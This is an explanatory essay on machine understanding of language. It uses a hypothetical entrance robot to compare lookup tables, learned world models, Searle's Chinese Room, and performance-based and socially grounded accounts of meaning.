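| The door jams open, and a visitor says "It's freezing in here" | Sends the command to close the door, which has no effect | May do something sensible if the recordings include similar breakdowns | Predicts that the hall will stay cold, so it turns up the heating and calls for a repair |
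| The company moves the robot to a building with a revolving door | Finds no matching lines | May cope if its training was varied enough | Needs a new plan of the building, but what it has on draughts and cold visitors still applies |
| In a heatwave, a sweating visitor walks in and says "It's freezing in here" | Finds no matching line, or closes the door if its lines leave out the temperature | May recognise the joke from the tone of voice | Detects that the remark can't be literally true, but gets the joke only if its model of visitors includes people who say the opposite of what they mean |

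The jammed door presents the entrance robot with the same kind of problem as the classroom window that a painter has sealed shut. The joke is harder because it requires a model of people, and even a perfect model of the building would not help.

Researchers have begun to test robots on events like these. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of everyday conversation between people and robots, includes requests that fail halfway. For example, a robot that tries to fetch a box and finds it out of reach should say so. If someone asks the robot what the person who has just arrived at the entrance does for a living, it should answer that nobody has told it. Other items test whether the robot changes course when corrected after it has started to act.

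The trained network is the hardest of the three to predict, because nobody decided what it would represent. It may have developed a model of the hall much like the third robot's, or rely on thousands of narrower regularities. Chen and colleagues describe a network trained on taxi journeys that predicted routes well, although its predictions implied a map with impossible streets. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) proposes that this is typical. Its "fractured understanding hypothesis" is that such systems often do understand, but in fragments that are rarely completely general. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) discusses robots that turn words and images directly into movements, and notes that their success with reworded instructions leaves it unclear how strongly the language is grounded.

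### Could a big enough table pass every test?

The first robot fails only because its table is incomplete. Moore's imaginary table has a line for everything, including jammed doors, revolving doors and jokes about the weather, so no test of behaviour could distinguish a robot using it from the third robot.

But nobody could build that table. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows $1000^{20} = 10^{60}$ sequences of 20 words. Even if only one in a billion made sense, the table would need $10^{51}$ lines, more than the number of atoms in the Earth (about $10^{50}$). Including camera images and what visitors said earlier would make it larger still. A real robot that coped with a wide range of new events would therefore need a more compact method than looking up answers, and keeping track of the door is an obvious candidate. Such wide-ranging success is good evidence, though not proof, that the robot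 has some kind of model.

A high score on familiar cases is much weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues compare two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP contains a list of real measurements. EQUATION calculates the distance from

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2,$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $t$ is the time. EQUATION ignores air resistance, so on one test it gets 76% of answers right and LOOK-UP gets 83%. But for a time that isn't on its list, LOOK-UP has no answer at all. Someone who judged by the first test alone would pick the wrong program for almost any other purpose.

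Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, work out what a record can establish. They define understanding entirely by performance, within a stated range of questions. Each answer $a$ to a question $q$ gets a score $S(q,a)$ between 0 and 1, and a score of 0 means the answer is ridiculous. A system understands the range if

$$\mathbb{E}[S] \ge PG \quad\text{and}\quad P(S = 0) \le RID.$$

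The first condition requires the average score to reach a passing grade $PG$, such as 0.7. The second limits how often the system gives ridiculous answers, perhaps to one in a thousand. The system may make ordinary mistakes, and "I don't know" is sometimes the best answer. If a visitor wants the door closed, turning up the heating would be a poor response, and locking the visitor outside would be a ridiculous one.

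If a robot responds ridiculously to a share $r$ of requests, the chance that it never does so in $n$ randomly chosen requests is $(1-r)^n$. For $r = 0.001$, this chance falls below 5% at about 3,000 requests. A robot at a busy entrance might receive that many in a week, so a winter without a ridiculous response is strong evidence that each robot's rate is lower than one in a thousand.

However, this calculation applies only to requests like those in the sample. All three robots pass for this entrance in winter, but the record contains nothing about revolving doors. Leyton-Brown and Shoham would probably still reject the first robot, because they want the range to be natural and to include ordinary rephrasings of every question. The porter's visitors may never have used some of these rephrasings, such as "Brr!"

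Explanations can also reduce the number of questions a tester needs to ask. If the robot explains that it closed the door because cold air was coming in, that implies it would leave the door open if the air outside were warmer. One explanation therefore answers many questions the tester hasn't asked. But the explanation helps only if the robot would act that way, and a table could contain explanations unconnected to its other entries.

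### Searle inside the robot

Leyton-Brown and Shoham's approach rules out a robot that passes every test but understands nothing. The best-known argument that such a robot could exist is the Chinese Room, from Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle also notes that people say an automatic door "knows" when to open because of its photoelectric cell, but he thinks this is a metaphor and that the door understands nothing in the literal sense.

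Searle was responding to a program from Yale University that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, the program could answer no, although the story doesn't mention this. Some researchers took such answers to show that the program literally understood the story.

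In reply, Searle imagines being locked in a room with a rule book. The book is in English and identifies Chinese characters only by shape, so he can give perfect answers about a story without understanding a word of it. A computer that follows the same rules has nothing that Searle lacks, so following the program can't be enough for understanding.

One response is that Searle is only part of a system that includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that if he memorised the rules and worked outdoors, the system would be entirely inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, compares this to Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde sharing one body. On his view, the person who carries out the process doesn't understand Chinese, but the process might, if it meets certain other conditions.

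The robot reply is more relevant to the entrance. On this view, a computer shut in a room can't learn what a hamburger is, but one with a camera, arms and legs could. Searle answers by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back operate the motors, but he doesn't know this. At the entrance, one character would arrive when a visitor spoke and another when the camera detected an open door. Searle would look up the pair and hand back a third character, which would make the robot close the door. He would know nothing about doors or visitors, and he concludes that the robot has no thoughts about them either.

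This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that attaching a camera to a fixed program creates understanding. It is weaker as an argument that no robot could understand, because it moves from what the man inside lacks to what the robot lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts the philosopher Jerry Fodor's objection that a man shuffling symbols may be the wrong kind of causal link between a robot and the world, but this doesn't show that every link would be wrong. The entry also notes that if someone asked the robot in Chinese what it saw, it might describe the person in front of it, while Searle, inside the robot, would say by telephone that he saw the same four walls. This suggests that whoever understands the Chinese question, if anyone does, is not Searle.

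Suppose the robot had learned its job by trial and error, starting with random settings, opening and closing doors, and adjusting its settings according to whether visitors stopped complaining. Learning is itself a program, so Searle could carry it out too. He would now also follow rules for changing some numbers in a ledger after each result, and he would understand no more than before. If the original argument worked, it also works for a robot that learns.

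According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Tim Crane thinks Searle would soon work out what the symbols meant if he started acting among Chinese people. That is plausible, but mostly because Searle could then see for himself and use everything he already knew about restaurants, whereas inside the robot he has only the symbols to go on.

Learning does undermine a different part of Searle's case. Searle says that any meaning a computer's symbols appear to have is solely in the minds of the people who program and use it. This is convincing for a rule book, because somebody who knew Chinese had to write it. But although visitors' complaints guided the robot's learning, nobody told it which of its internal states should go with open doors. One state came to track open doors because this helped the robot respond correctly, which is roughly what Coelho Mollo and Millière require for a state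 to be about something.

Searle's answer therefore shows only that running the program isn't enough for understanding, which supporters of the robot reply already accept. It doesn't show that a robot with this history understands nothing. Even *There must be encapsulated nonconceptual content in vision* (2025), which agrees with Searle that camera signals would be "just more Chinese" to the man in the room, looks for an answer to his argument in the causal relation between the whole system, including its sensors, and the outside world.

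The remaining disagreement is largely about consciousness. Searle continued to think of meaning as subjective and tied to conscious experience. Harnad has argued that even a robot whose symbols are connected to the world might lack the feeling of understanding. If understanding requires such a feeling, sensing and acting may not be enough. But the thought experiment shows only that Searle wouldn't share any feelings the learning robot had, not that it had none. Searle doesn't rule out machines that understand, since he thinks people are such machines. He leaves it to science to find out which other materials could produce understanding.

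### Three philosophies of understanding, and a combination

Philosophers of language have other ways to judge the three robots. A chapter by Christopher Potts, Thomas Icard and colleagues in the Stanford University report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) groups these approaches into three positions. The chapter separates the question of what understanding is from the question of how to find out whether a system has it.

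For an internalist, understanding language means retrieving the right internal structures in response to words. The third robot does this and the second may, but a lookup table doesn't, even if it is complete.

Referentialists hold that a listener who understands a sentence can tell what would make it true. The robot would have to judge correctly whether "The door is still open" is true, even when the door is ajar or made of very clean glass. A robot that closed the door whenever anyone asked, but couldn't tell whether the door had closed, would not meet this standard.

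For a pragmatist, a system understands if it is disposed to use language in the right way, whatever is inside it. The complete table would therefore understand as well as the third robot does. The table based on the porter's visitors wouldn't, because it responds correctly only to remarks that somebody has already made.

The chapter points out that tests of behaviour are ideal for pragmatists but imperfect for internalists and referentialists. A crude system may pass because the test is flawed, and a system with the right structures may fail for some unrelated reason. Internalists and referentialists therefore also need to look inside the system. The chapter also suggests that researchers who blame the test whenever a system passes it may never have been pragmatists.

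Leyton-Brown and Shoham take the opposite side. They think internalism and referentialism contain reasonable intuitions but are too vague to apply. For example, it is unclear whether linking words to any database would count as having semantics. They follow the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, for whom two ideas with the same practical consequences are the same idea. On that view, looking inside the robot adds nothing to what we can learn from its answers.

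Potts later combined performance with internal structure. In the summary of a talk that NAVER LABS Europe (2022) hosted, Potts proposes that a system has achieved grounded language understanding in a domain if it meets two conditions:

1. It succeeds at hard behavioural tasks in that domain.
2. It does so according to a correct causal model of the domain and of the language people use to describe it.

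At the entrance, the causal model would include the facts that an open door lets in cold air, cold air makes people uncomfortable, and uncomfortable people say things like "It's freezing in here". To check whether a robot used such a model, engineers could look for an internal state that records whether the door is open and switch it to "closed" while the real door stayed open. If a visitor then complained of the cold and the robot turned up the heating instead of closing the door, it must have used that state to interpret the remark. Researchers did something similar when they changed Othello-GPT's internal record of a disc.

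Potts's criterion has the practical advantage of ruling out both the lucky table and the well-informed robot that never acts on its information. Another advantage is that it applies to one domain at a time, so a robot could meet it for doors and heating but fail it for jokes. The criterion's weakness is the word "correct", since nobody has a complete causal model of why visitors say what they say.

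### Why COREF didn't mean "square"

All these accounts concern a single robot and its surroundings. In *Societal Grounding is Essential to Meaningful Language Use* (2006), DeVault, Oved and Stone argue that the relation with other speakers matters most. Their example is COREF, a program that described shapes on a screen so that a user could pick out the right one.

COREF counted a shape as a square if it was a rectangle with

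$$\frac{\text{length}}{\text{width}} \le 1 + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ allows for errors in measurement. In one conversation, the tolerance was too generous, and COREF called a red rectangle "a square". The user asked whether it meant a rectangle, and it answered no. The user then told it that there was no square. COREF ignored this and added that the square was solid.

DeVault and colleagues reject the idea that COREF didn't mean what people mean by "square" because its definition was wrong or because it had never seen a square. Putnam's speakers mean elms by "elm" without being able to recognise one, and perhaps without ever having seen one. It would be unfair to require more of a program than of its users. So neither accurate perception of a thing nor contact with it is necessary to mean it by a word. Perception isn't sufficient either, because a speaker could have seen plenty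 of squares and still ignore how other people use the word.

They propose two conditions instead. The speaker's internal symbol must have got its meaning either from perceiving an example or from hearing somebody else use the word. The speaker must also keep trying to make the symbol fit new evidence, including what other people say. COREF failed the second condition. A better version would have asked whether the solid shape wasn't a square, accepted the answer and reduced $\varepsilon$.

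Suppose the staff at the entrance call the space between the two sets of doors "the airlock". A visitor asks the robot to wait there, and it goes to the lift. Somebody tells it, "No, that's the lift." On DeVault and colleagues' account, the robot's grasp of "airlock" depends on whether it then revises its use of the word. A camera would help it do this, but a robot that saw poorly and responded to corrections would mean more by the word than one that saw well and ignored them.

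This account persuasively explains why COREF's "square" seems empty, but it explains understanding less completely. DeVault and colleagues distinguish meaning from understanding. On their view, a speaker can mean elms by "elm" while understanding very little about them, and the speaker understands more as its beliefs become truer and its perception more accurate. The corrected robot would mean the right place by "airlock" before it had any idea what the place was for.

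*On General Language Understanding* (2023) adds another social requirement. In conversation, people treat "I understand" as a commitment as well as a sign of what is going on in the speaker's head. If the robot tells a visitor that it will let her colleague in later and then doesn't, she may ask why, and she will expect somebody to take responsibility. Her complaint will presumably go to the building's manager. The paper expresses doubt that this kind of commitment can ever be separated from human involvement.

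### Which disagreements are about the word?

Chen and colleagues offer a way to sort out these positions. They treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and ask people to specify both before they argue. In the question "Does the robot understand?", the system could be the network alone or the network together with the engineers who update it, and the target could be requests about doors, English in general or the people who come in.

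Chen and colleagues then distinguish two main kinds of account. Model-based accounts identify understanding with something inside the system, and ability-based accounts identify it with what the system can do. Either kind can add a requirement about history, such as having learned about doors from actual doors, or about experience, such as having felt cold. They don't choose between these accounts. They imagine four scientists debating whether an AI system understands anxiety, one with evidence about its internal states, one about its performance, one about its history and one about its experience. Unless the scientists explain what they mean by understanding, they will be arguing about different things.

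Applied to the entrance, this separates questions that evidence could settle from one that it couldn't.

| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Can the robot cope with a jammed door? | Jam the door |
| Does it keep track of whether the door is open, and use this to interpret remarks? | Change the internal state and see what the robot does |
| Did it learn this from real doors? | Examine how engineers built and trained it |
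| Does it change its use of a word when somebody corrects it? | Correct it |
| Does it feel anything? | Nobody has an accepted method |
| Do the answers amount to understanding? | Decide what "understand" should mean |

The dispute over the complete lookup table is almost entirely about what the word "understanding" means. Moore could agree with Leyton-Brown and Shoham on everything the table would do and how it would do it, but they would still disagree about whether to call this understanding, and no experiment could settle that disagreement.

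With real robots, the same people also disagree about facts. Moore warns that machines will make unknown mistakes unless researchers can examine their representations, but this prediction could be wrong. Suppose engineers who had looked inside the trained network predicted its behaviour in the new building no better than engineers who had only seen its record. Leyton-Brown and Shoham would then have a strong case for ignoring the network's internals.

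Searle would deny that the dispute is about a word. He grants that understanding comes in degrees and that some cases are unclear, but he thinks others are clear either way, and that the computer has no understanding at all. If he means that the robot has no conscious experience, that is presumably a factual claim, although nobody knows how to check it. Whether understanding requires such experience is again partly a decision about how to use the word. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly traces many arguments about AI and understanding to different assumptions about what understanding requires, but cautions that clearer definitions alone can't determine whether a system understands.

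The best definition of understanding depends on why someone is asking. A manager who wants to move one of the robots to the building with the revolving door should care about its model of doors and people, because the record from the winter is little help in predicting how it will act there. A visitor who wonders whether shouting at the robot is cruel should care whether it feels anything, and a perfect model of the building wouldn't settle that.
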